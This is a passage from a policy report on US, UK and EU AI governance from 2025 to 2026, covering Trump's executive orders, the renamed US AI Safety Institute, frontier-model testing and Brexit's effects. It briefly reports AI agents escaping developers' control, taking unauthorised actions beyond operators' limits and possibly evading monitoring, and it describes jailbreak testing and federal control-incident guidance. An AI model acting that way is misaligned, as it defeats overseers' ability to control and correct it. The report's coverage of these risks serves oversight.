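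One heading in the plan is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The plan does not tell officials to leave these bodies, and GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* explains that they are to argue vigorously there for the American approach to governing AI. Biden's order, issued two days before China signed the Bletchley Declaration, had called for promoting safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". Under Trump's plan, officials might attend the same meetings for nearly the opposite purpose.

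The diplomacy section also covers evaluating frontier models for national security risks, so American and British testers could still work together on this subject. The EU had less basis for continued cooperation, because its member states are responsible for national security.

### The order against state AI laws

The US has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the nearest American equivalents to the EU's AI Act are state laws. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models. In December 2025, Trump tried to stop states from regulating AI in ways he considered excessive by issuing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

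The White House (2025) objected to state AI laws for three reasons. It argued that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups. It also argued that some states require companies to build ideological bias into their models, citing a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", and that some states regulate business beyond their own borders.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike it down or Congress to override it. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against the Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In June 2026, members of both parties proposed a draft bill that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws. If the lawsuit or the bill succeeds and strong federal rules don't replace the state laws, European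 regulators will have fewer American counterparts enforcing similar laws.

### Voluntary testing in 2026

Trump's next big order went in a different direction. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) links it to growing concern about frontier models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, which had improved greatly by the spring of 2026. Company executives were due at the White House for a signing ceremony on 21 May, but Trump cancelled it because he disliked the draft. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, he told reporters that he did not want "to get in the way" of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony.

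The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the main job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. They had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a framework for companies that choose to take part. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, another law firm's summary, sets out how it works:

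1. A developer can ask the government whether its model is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive the model.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

Trump's arrangement is voluntary, unlike Biden's reporting duty, and it differs in other ways too. Officials can receive the model itself and run their own tests, whereas under Biden they received documents. The 2026 benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, while Biden's order also covered biological weapons and loss of human control. Biden published a threshold based on computing power, so a foreign government could work out roughly which models it covered. Trump's agencies instead measure capability with a classified benchmark.

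The choice of agencies also matters to allies. Britain's partner under the 2024 memorandum is the US institute at NIST. The June order gives NIST's director only a consulting role, while the NSA, the Treasury and CISA design the tests. Britain may be able to learn the results through its long intelligence partnership with the NSA. The European AI Office has no comparable relationship, so the order probably widened the gap between what Britain and the EU can find out about American models.

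The framework was due on 1 August, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). Officials showed it to companies that month but did not publish it. Foreign governments therefore cannot check whether the agencies are allowed to share test results with them, or whether companies can forbid it.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

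On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

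Trump said at the time that he would choose somebody to oversee it. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The appointment is another sign that AI testing is moving towards the intelligence agencies. It also gives allied governments a senior official to call, which they lacked when the Treasury, the NSA and CISA shared responsibility.

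The White House insists that all of this is voluntary. On the day Trump signed the June order, it said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. The order itself bars the use of its frontier-model provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, accepts that the scheme is "voluntary in form" but points to the "significant institutional architecture" around it, including the classified benchmarks and the review period before release. Its subtitle calls the scheme a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications".

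A developer that ignores the framework breaks no law and faces no penalty under the order. But the US government also buys AI systems, controls exports and restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, so companies have good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. That pressure lasts only as long as the president wants it to. A company that takes part to please this administration might stop under the next one, and in the meantime allies can't know which tests will go ahead.

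### The revocation or the new policy?

Most of the change in American cooperation abroad seems to have come from the new policy rather than from the revocation of Order 14110. The revocation cancelled no international agreement, and the State and Commerce departments did not need the order to sign memoranda or attend meetings. The Trade and Technology Council started before the order, and its ministers stopped meeting while the order was still in force.

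Biden's deadlines for international work had also nearly all passed. Those for the standards plan and for a programme of guidance for developing countries had passed by the end of October 2024. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), the Biden administration reported meeting its goals apart from a few deadlines in 2025. One of those deadlines was probably for a progress report on the standards plan. If the Commerce Department finished the plan on the day it was due, the report was due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order.

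The administration's aims probably affected cooperation more than the revocation of Biden's Order 14110 did. If Trump had left the order in place but made the same appointments and published the same Action Plan, officials could have met the remaining deadlines with short reports and still spent their time promoting American exports. If he had revoked it but kept Biden's aims, the US and UK institutes could have carried on under their memorandum. The events of 2026 support this, because the administration returned to pre-release testing without restoring any of the order.

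The revocation itself ended the government's only compulsory source of information about the largest models before release, which left American officials with less to share with allies. It is not publicly known whether they ever shared any of this information, so the loss to Britain and the EU may have been small. The revocation also removed an incentive to accept voluntary tests, because developers that already had to report their test results had less reason to refuse them.

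The revocation is harder to judge as a signal. Trump announced the repeal and the "dominance" policy in the same week, so nobody can cleanly separate foreign governments' reactions to the two. The repeal may have persuaded some governments that American promises on AI last only as long as a presidency, though they could have drawn the same conclusion from the 2024 Republican platform.

### What a Democratic Congress can change

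Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Before the election, Republicans held the Senate by 53 seats to 47 and the House by 218 to 212 (Financial Express, *US Midterms 2026*, 2026). Democrats will have at least 54 senators and, the Associated Press estimates, about 255 of the 435 House members (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026).

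These majorities are large enough to pass bills in the House but not to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto", although NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes him adding that "at some point we'll probably make deals". A law giving the US institute a permanent testing role would therefore need his signature or many Republican votes. The bipartisan draft on state AI laws might be a chance to bargain for such a law, since the administration wants something from Congress there.

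Spending bills give Democrats more leverage, because the government needs the bills to keep running. Congress passes 12 a year and can attach conditions. For example, it could set aside money for the US institute's work with foreign partners or require regular reports on the US-UK memorandum. But the first full budget year that the new Congress will fund doesn't begin until October 2027, about fifteen months before Trump's term ends.

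Congressional oversight doesn't require the president's signature, so from January Democratic committee chairs can demand the unpublished testing framework and question officials about the NSA's benchmark, behind closed doors if necessary. They could also ask whether test results are shared with the UK or the EU. They may investigate other matters before AI, since NPR lists the independence of the Justice Department and the Trump family's business interests among the likely subjects. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* names Musk as a possible target because he is a former Trump adviser, not because xAI signed the accord.

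The Senate can also hold up nominees, and Cabinet appointments will now need some Democratic votes. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, expects foreign governments to find a stronger congressional counterweight to a president whose decisions shape their access to American technology. But Congress can block action more easily than it can initiate it. The president still decides whether to send a delegation to a summit, propose a joint test or sign a memorandum, and Congress cannot negotiate in his place. For example, the US signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, but the Senate cannot vote on it as a treaty until the president submits it. Even then, about a dozen Republicans would have to join the Democrats to approve it.

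## What happened to the US AI Safety Institute?

Donald Trump kept the US AI Safety Institute, though many people who worked on AI policy had expected him to close it if he won the 2024 election. By May 2026 the institute had testing agreements with five leading developers, up from two under Joe Biden. But the Trump administration has also renamed it twice, rewritten its mission, gone through two directors between April and July 2026 and, according to press reports, told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. These changes have made it harder for other governments to rely on the institute.

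### An institute without a law of its own

Biden's Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, in the week of the Bletchley summit. The department set it up inside NIST, which already had legal powers to research ways of measuring AI and to help industry write voluntary standards, and Congress passed no law to create it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* says Biden's Executive Order 14110 established the institute, but the order doesn't name it. Trump therefore didn't abolish the institute when he revoked the order on his first day.

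A commerce secretary could still have closed the institute without asking Congress. It had $10 million and around a dozen staff, so few jobs or contracts depended on it. It was also closely associated with Biden's AI policy.

The early signs in 2025 fitted the prediction. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February, and the institute took no part in that month's AI summit in Paris. In May, however, Axios's *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration planned to rename the institute rather than close it. An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities, including international work, and the planned name kept the word "safety".

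### Testing models with Britain

The administration inherited an institute that had only just begun to test unreleased models. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their major new models before and after release, according to MeriTalk. It planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

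The two institutes then jointly tested two models before release. They published their results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, and UK AISI published its account of the tests on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The tests measured how well each model could help with biological research, carry out cyberattacks, and write software or develop AI. The institutes compared the scores with those of models already on the market to see whether the new models added to the danger.

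The American testers also tested Claude with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Most worked, as they had on other companies' models. The Americans tested o1 on 40 public cybersecurity challenges. It solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best of the older models, including three cryptography problems that none of those models had solved.

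The institutes had limited time, called their findings preliminary, and did not judge whether either model was safe enough to release. Still, two governments had together examined a private company's unreleased product and published what they found, five months before the US institute was renamed.

### A new name and a new mission

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST (2025), it would stay within NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI. At an awards ceremony a week earlier, Lutnick had described what he wanted. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him asking "Is this a safe model?" and promising that "we're not going to regulate it".

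The table compares the institute's work in 2024, as Araujo and colleagues described it, with its mission since June 2025. The description of the mission comes from NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the institute's third name.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety of advanced AI | Help industry to test, secure and exploit commercial AI |
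| Risks to test for | Misuse of advanced AI, including cyber, chemical and biological misuse | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | Not a separate task | Assess adversaries' models, including hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and follow international competition |
| Standards | Develop guidelines and shared testing practices | Help industry to write voluntary standards and ensure US "dominance" of international ones |
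| Foreign governments | Partners in research and in building scientific consensus | Guard against their "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" |
| Power to regulate | None | None |

The task of opposing foreign rules is the biggest change for other governments. The mission doesn't define when a rule becomes burdensome, so the US government decides. The most obvious target is the EU's AI Act, because most of the leading developers it covers are American. In July 2024 the institute opened a technical dialogue with the European AI Office, which enforces the Act. Since June 2025 the institute has also had to represent the US against rules like those the Office enforces.

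People disagreed about how much the rest had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Others saw a retreat from safety. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that in May 2026 NIST also took "safety" out of the name of the institute's consortium and changed its scope, as the AI Action Plan had recommended. The consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, had advised on measuring AI safety. NIST kept its working groups on chemical and biological security, on risks and impacts, and on bias in generative AI.

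Carson's reading is right about the testing itself, which focused on cyberattacks and biological weapons in 2024 and continued to do so, but not about its purpose. A body set up to make AI safe has a reason to share its results with any government facing the same risks, but if its job is to serve American industry, it first has to consider whether sharing them would help a competitor or a foreign regulator.

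### Five developers instead of two

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before and after release and joint research. Developers may hand over models with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This makes the tests more informative, because when a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn that the safeguard worked that time but not what the model could do for someone who got past it.

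According to OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre also renegotiated the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. The new terms are not public, so it is unclear whether the British institute still has the role the Americans planned for it in 2024.

By then the centre claimed to have completed more than 40 evaluations. That would be many for such a small body, but outsiders can't check the number. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted in July that the centre had published assessments of Chinese models but revealed little about how it evaluates models in general. Some evaluations may have taken weeks and others a day.

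According to NIST, the centre also has a memorandum to help the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI before agencies buy it. If the centre had closed in May 2026, several companies and at least one other agency would have noticed, which was probably not true of its predecessor in January 2025.

### Directors and publications

The centre then had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, but he held the post for only four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him when it realised he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him and left in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI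 Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said everybody had understood Fall's appointment to be interim. Arvind Raman, who runs all of NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

Between these two departures, administration officials reportedly told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out Trump's order of 2 June. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the report, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The centre was to continue testing and working with other agencies. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme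 for coordinating reports of software flaws, and NDTV noted that the centre was not on the list of participants.

Despite the pause, the American and British institutes published a joint assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks between its launch on 16 July and the planned release of its weights. UK AISI said K3 trailed the leading American frontier models. CAISI also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released a week after the Journal's report. Officials seem to have been more willing to publish the weaknesses of Chinese models than the strengths of American ones, which might help attackers or embarrass a developer.

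In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News, 2026). Two former officials told the news agency anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre.

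Critics fear that the informal reporting arrangement could let officials alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. The evidence for the arrangement is weaker than the evidence for the change of directors, because it comes from two people who had already left the government and nobody has published a document that sets it out. But the arrangement would fit the June order, which had already moved the design of the main cyber tests from NIST to the Treasury and the security agencies.

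### The third name

The institute got its third name between 29 September and 16 October 2026. On 29 September Trump signed an order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in official communications. By 16 October NIST was calling the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, a Space.com report on how NASA is complying, the order also tells agencies not to acknowledge the change of terms in public, which may be why a more exact date is hard to establish.

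This renaming had much less effect than the first. The mission on NIST's page matches the June 2025 version almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The order kept the government's existing definition of AI and doesn't require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The developers presumably didn't have to sign anything again.

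### The October guidance

The institute published guidance with the NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, which is the best evidence that it still functions. The guidance is for organisations that train or test AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. It followed months of reports about agents escaping their developers' control. According to the National Law Review, this was the US government's first effort to advise developers and users of such agents on reducing the risks.

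NIST and its partners define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The source of the trouble is the AI system itself, rather than someone attacking a computer system as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, the agencies count that as an instruction, so it is not a control incident. They also define a near miss, so that companies can report events that almost went wrong.

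Under the ten recommended practices, developers should give agents only the access they need and assume that the agents will find any gap in the controls. They should monitor the agents and protect the monitoring systems from them. After an incident, they should preserve the evidence, shut down the agents involved and restart them only once they have checked that the new controls would have caught the problem. They should also tell anyone whose systems the agents damaged, meet their legal reporting duties and volunteer further details to CAISI and the NSA.

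All of this is voluntary. The National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, which would give them some force in contracts and lawsuits. Nobody has yet tested that in court.

The institute's staff had been working on the subject at least since the spring. *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides dated 14 May (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), traces this work to a passage in Trump's Action Plan on preparing for failures of AI systems. The guidance is hard to reconcile with the view that the institute no longer works on safety, because an agent that ignores its operator's limits is a textbook case of what safety researchers call loss of control. The institute's June 2025 mission doesn't mention that risk. The guidance also shows that the staff can still publish, at least when the document gives advice rather than test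 results and two security agencies have put their names to it.

### Attempts to write it into law

Members of both parties want to give the institute a legal basis. Committees in both chambers approved bills to do so in 2024, but neither became law. At a hearing in January 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, announced a new attempt, arguing that it was unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the hearing that he supported a statute, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. But he wanted the centre to focus on standards, while Obernolte stressed its evaluations of models.

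Congress usually authorises a federal programme first, often with an amount for each year, and then appropriates money in a separate spending bill, which can provide less. For fiscal 2026 it appropriated up to $10 million for the centre, about the same as in 2024. That is roughly one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill on 4 June that proposed $100 million a year for three years (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Obernolte's separate bill on the centre would authorise only $20 million a year, from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered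 an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The bill would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI.

By 17 September the House had not voted on any of the committee's AI bills. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and said that a combined bill might be ready for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A proposal to use the package to suspend some state AI laws for three years has drawn the most opposition. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again. The Democrats who take over the House that month may well want to, given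 that the committee vote was unanimous.

A statute would stop a commerce secretary from closing the institute unilaterally. It wouldn't have prevented most of what happened in 2026, because a president could still dismiss the director, and officials could still withhold reports unless the law required publication. A budget of $100 million would probably matter more than a statute, because the institute could then hire enough people to test models regularly with partners abroad.

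### What Britain and the EU still get

Britain could still work with the American institute. A month after the pause on publications, the two institutes agreed a method, tested Kimi K3 and published the results, all within days. The 2024 tests had covered Claude and o1, unreleased American models that the British could examine only because the companies allowed it, whereas Moonshot was about to let anybody download K3. The partnership also did not prevent Britain from losing access to some American models for a time in 2026.

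The limits on publishing probably hurt the EU more than Britain. British testers can talk to their American counterparts under the 2024 memorandum, and UK AISI runs its own tests. The European AI Office has had a dialogue with the US institute but no comparable record of joint tests, so it depended more on what the Americans published. Smaller countries without a testing body had no other source, and some have turned to Britain. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said in April that many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI after its test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

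The turnover of directors is a smaller loss, but it is awkward for partners who work through personal contacts. Since April 2026, a British official planning a joint test has had to deal with Burns, then Fall, then Raman, who also has the rest of NIST to run. Technical staff can keep a project going without a permanent director, as they evidently did with K3, but only someone with the authority can commit new money or people.

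The informal link to the White House could reduce other governments' trust in the results. To accept an American test in place of its own, a European regulator has to believe that nobody changed the findings for political reasons. The mission of guarding against foreign rules already gave the EU a reason for doubt, and the reported link adds another. The link matters less to British testers who run the same tests alongside the Americans, because they can see the data themselves.

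The October guidance is the most useful thing the institute has given foreign partners since it was first renamed. It is public, and its definition of a control incident doesn't depend on American law, so the UK or the EU could adopt it under any name. It would be particularly useful to the EU, because the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. A company that recorded incidents the same way in the US and the EU could send the EU its compulsory report and voluntarily send much the same report to CAISSI.

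## What did Brexit change for AI cooperation?

Brexit took Britain out of the EU, whose institutions wrote the AI Act, and left British governments free to decide whether to regulate AI at all. Since then they have founded and funded an AI testing institute and promised a law on the most powerful models, but have not passed one. Britain could have made some of these political choices as an EU member.

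### Outside the AI Act

Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020 and stopped following most EU law at the end of that year. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. By then Britain had lost its seat in the Council, its commissioner and its 73 members of the European Parliament, so it had no vote on the Act.

The UK's absence from the Council may have affected the EU's AI Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for general-purpose models. Blocking a law in the Council normally requires at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. The three countries had enough people but needed a fourth government, and Rishi Sunak's, which was in no hurry to legislate on AI, might have joined them. They later accepted a compromise, so it is uncertain whether they would have blocked the law even with the UK's support.

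Britain has no say in how the EU applies the AI Act either. The European AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other systems and coordinate through the European AI Board, on which each member state has one representative. Academics at British universities helped chair the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but the Commission chose them as individuals.

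British companies still have to comply with the Act when they sell in the EU. Suppose a firm in Leeds sells a bank in Dublin software that ranks job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use, so once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, the firm must manage the risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact. If it sells the same software to a bank in Manchester that recruits only in Britain, the Act doesn't apply.

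The EU's AI Act requires some high-risk products to have a certificate from an approved testing body. The EU approves bodies from a non-member country only if it has an agreement with that country, and it has none with Britain that covers the Act. A British testing company therefore needs an EU subsidiary to issue these certificates.

### What the trade agreement covers

The EU and the UK concluded the Trade and Cooperation Agreement (TCA), a binding treaty, in December 2020. It has a section on digital trade but contains little on AI. Neither side may require companies to store data on its own territory or charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They must exchange information on the regulation of digital trade, including emerging technologies, but each keeps the right to make its own rules.

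One article of the treaty between Britain and the EU could affect AI testing. It bars each side from forcing the other's companies to hand over their source code, with exceptions for courts, competition authorities and some regulators. If Britain ever made pre-release testing compulsory, a French developer might cite this article to withhold its code. The article doesn't mention model weights, so lawyers could argue about whether it protects them. American developers couldn't use it, since the treaty covers only British and EU companies.

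Personal data can flow from the EU to Britain because the Commission has decided that British law protects it adequately. The Commission renewed that decision in December 2025 but can withdraw it, and the treaty doesn't guarantee that data can flow without the decision. Regulators have also made narrower arrangements, such as one between the Commission and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, for joint training, expert dialogues and studies on online safety. The European Parliament welcomed this arrangement in November 2025 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It also asked Britain not to stray too far from the principles of the EU's laws on digital markets and online services.

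Regulators can cooperate in this way without a new treaty, but Britain has an incentive not to diverge much from EU rules. If it weakened data protection to help AI developers, for example, it could lose the Commission's adequacy decision, which would make transfers of personal data from the EU more expensive.

### Research and standards

The TCA also provided for British membership of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, but the Commission delayed this during a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland. The two sides settled that dispute in February 2023 and agreed on Horizon in September. Since January 2024 British researchers have been able to lead Horizon projects and receive EU grants, although the EU can exclude non-EU countries from some sensitive calls. Britain joined EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, in May 2024. The current Horizon programme ends in 2027,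 so Britain will have to negotiate its place in the next one.

Brexit changed less in technical standards. The AI Act requires qualities such as accuracy and human oversight but leaves much of the detail to European standards, and regulators presume that a company that follows these standards meets the matching parts of the Act. CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations drafting the AI standards, are associations of national standards bodies and not part of the EU. The British Standards Institution (BSI) is still a member of both, so its experts can work on the text. But a 2022 EU regulation lets only the national bodies of member states and their closest partners make the formal decisions on standards that the Commission has requested, so BSI's influence lies mostly in the drafting.

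### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland follows many EU rules on goods so that lorries can cross the border with Ireland without checks. The Windsor Framework, which settled the dispute over this arrangement in 2023, kept a list of the EU laws that apply there. At the summit of 20 November 2026, British and EU leaders promised to protect the framework's "vital role in avoiding a hard border", according to the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026).

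The list of EU laws that apply in Northern Ireland predates the AI Act. When the EU amends a law on the list, the change normally applies there. However, 30 of the 90 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly, from at least two parties, can ask the UK government to stop it. A new law applies only if the UK and the EU agree to add it to the list. Under UK rules, ministers normally need support from both unionists and nationalists in the Assembly before agreeing.

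The AI Act is mostly new law, but it also amends several older laws, including EU rules on approving vehicles. Future technical rules made under those laws will have to take the Act's AI requirements into account, so parts of the Act could reach Northern Ireland indirectly. EU safety rules for goods such as machinery, toys and medical devices already apply there, and the Act uses many of the same rules to decide which AI components are high-risk. A manufacturer in Belfast that sells in Dublin will have to comply with the Act in any case.

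In Article 2 of the framework, Britain also promised that Brexit would not reduce certain rights in Northern Ireland, including some protections against discrimination. The EU and UK DAGs (2026), the TCA's advisory groups of businesses, unions and other organisations, called for "full respect" of that promise. Someone in Belfast unfairly rejected by an AI hiring tool might try to rely on it.

### Three prime ministers

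None of this told British governments what to do about AI at home. The table sets out what three prime ministers chose.

| | Rishi Sunak, October 2022 to July 2024 | Keir Starmer, July 2024 to July 2026 | Andy Burnham, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI legislation | None; existing regulators apply five principles | Promised a law on the most powerful models but introduced no bill | Wants international principles first; added a clause on AI agents to a cybersecurity bill |
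| Testing institute | Founded it with about £100 million | Renamed it and narrowed its focus to security | More money, and an offer to share its expertise with other countries |
| The EU | Settled the Northern Ireland dispute and rejoined Horizon | Began a "reset"; first EU-UK summit, May 2025 | Second summit, November 2026; digital partnership planned |

The UK's 2024 general election changed policy towards the EU more than policy on AI. The Centre for European Reform's *EU-UK relations* (2026) recounts that Labour's manifesto promised to "reset the relationship". In office, Labour signed new treaties with France and Germany. At the first summit, in London, the UK and the EU issued three documents. The Centre describes one of them as "largely a recitation of international issues" on which they already agreed.

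Burnham replaced Starmer without a general election. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times's judgment that AI seemed "largely peripheral" for him in July. By the end of November, he had promised to take personal charge of the country's defences against AI risks. In the months between, the Department for Work and Pensions suffered a cyberattack that he suspected AI tools had helped to carry out, and UK AISI sent a warning letter. These events seem to explain the shift better than the change of prime minister does.

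### Founding and renaming the institute

Sunak's government started UK AISI in April 2023 as a £100 million taskforce led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. It became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November. Labour kept it, although ministers could have closed it without asking Parliament. It has also continued after its original parent department ceased to exist.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier Britain, like the US, had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Many observers saw the new name as a gesture to the Trump administration, which renamed its own institute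 four months later. Kyle said the aim was to protect the public and national security, and both explanations could be true.

The institute's later work suggests that the change was narrower than the new name implied. It kept testing frontier models, and its letter to Burnham in November 2026 dealt with AI systems that might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement. Safety researchers had raised concerns about losing control of AI long before ministers put "security" in the institute's name. The change did more harm to work on bias, because no other British body tests frontier models on the same scale.

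Funding has grown under Labour. The Associated Press's comparison with the American institute implies a budget of around $80 million a year for the British institute. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government set aside another £500 million in the autumn Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That came on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review. Each sum covers several purposes, so the institute's share is unclear.

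### The AI bill that didn't arrive

Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and repeated the promise in that July's King's Speech, the government's list of planned laws. Ministers then put the bill off several times. Press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay partly to a wish to avoid clashing with the new American administration. In June 2025 Kyle was discussing a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. Starmer left office without introducing one, and in September 2026 Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress under Burnham either.

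Parliament has pressed the government to act. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI law in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describing existing law as "patchy and confused". It found that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms but no single body coordinates them. It also criticised developers' freedom to pass legal liability to organisations that use their systems and often know less about the risks. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence", meaning AI capable of seriously damaging British security. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one had no government support.

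At Labour's conference in the autumn, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the lack of an AI bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

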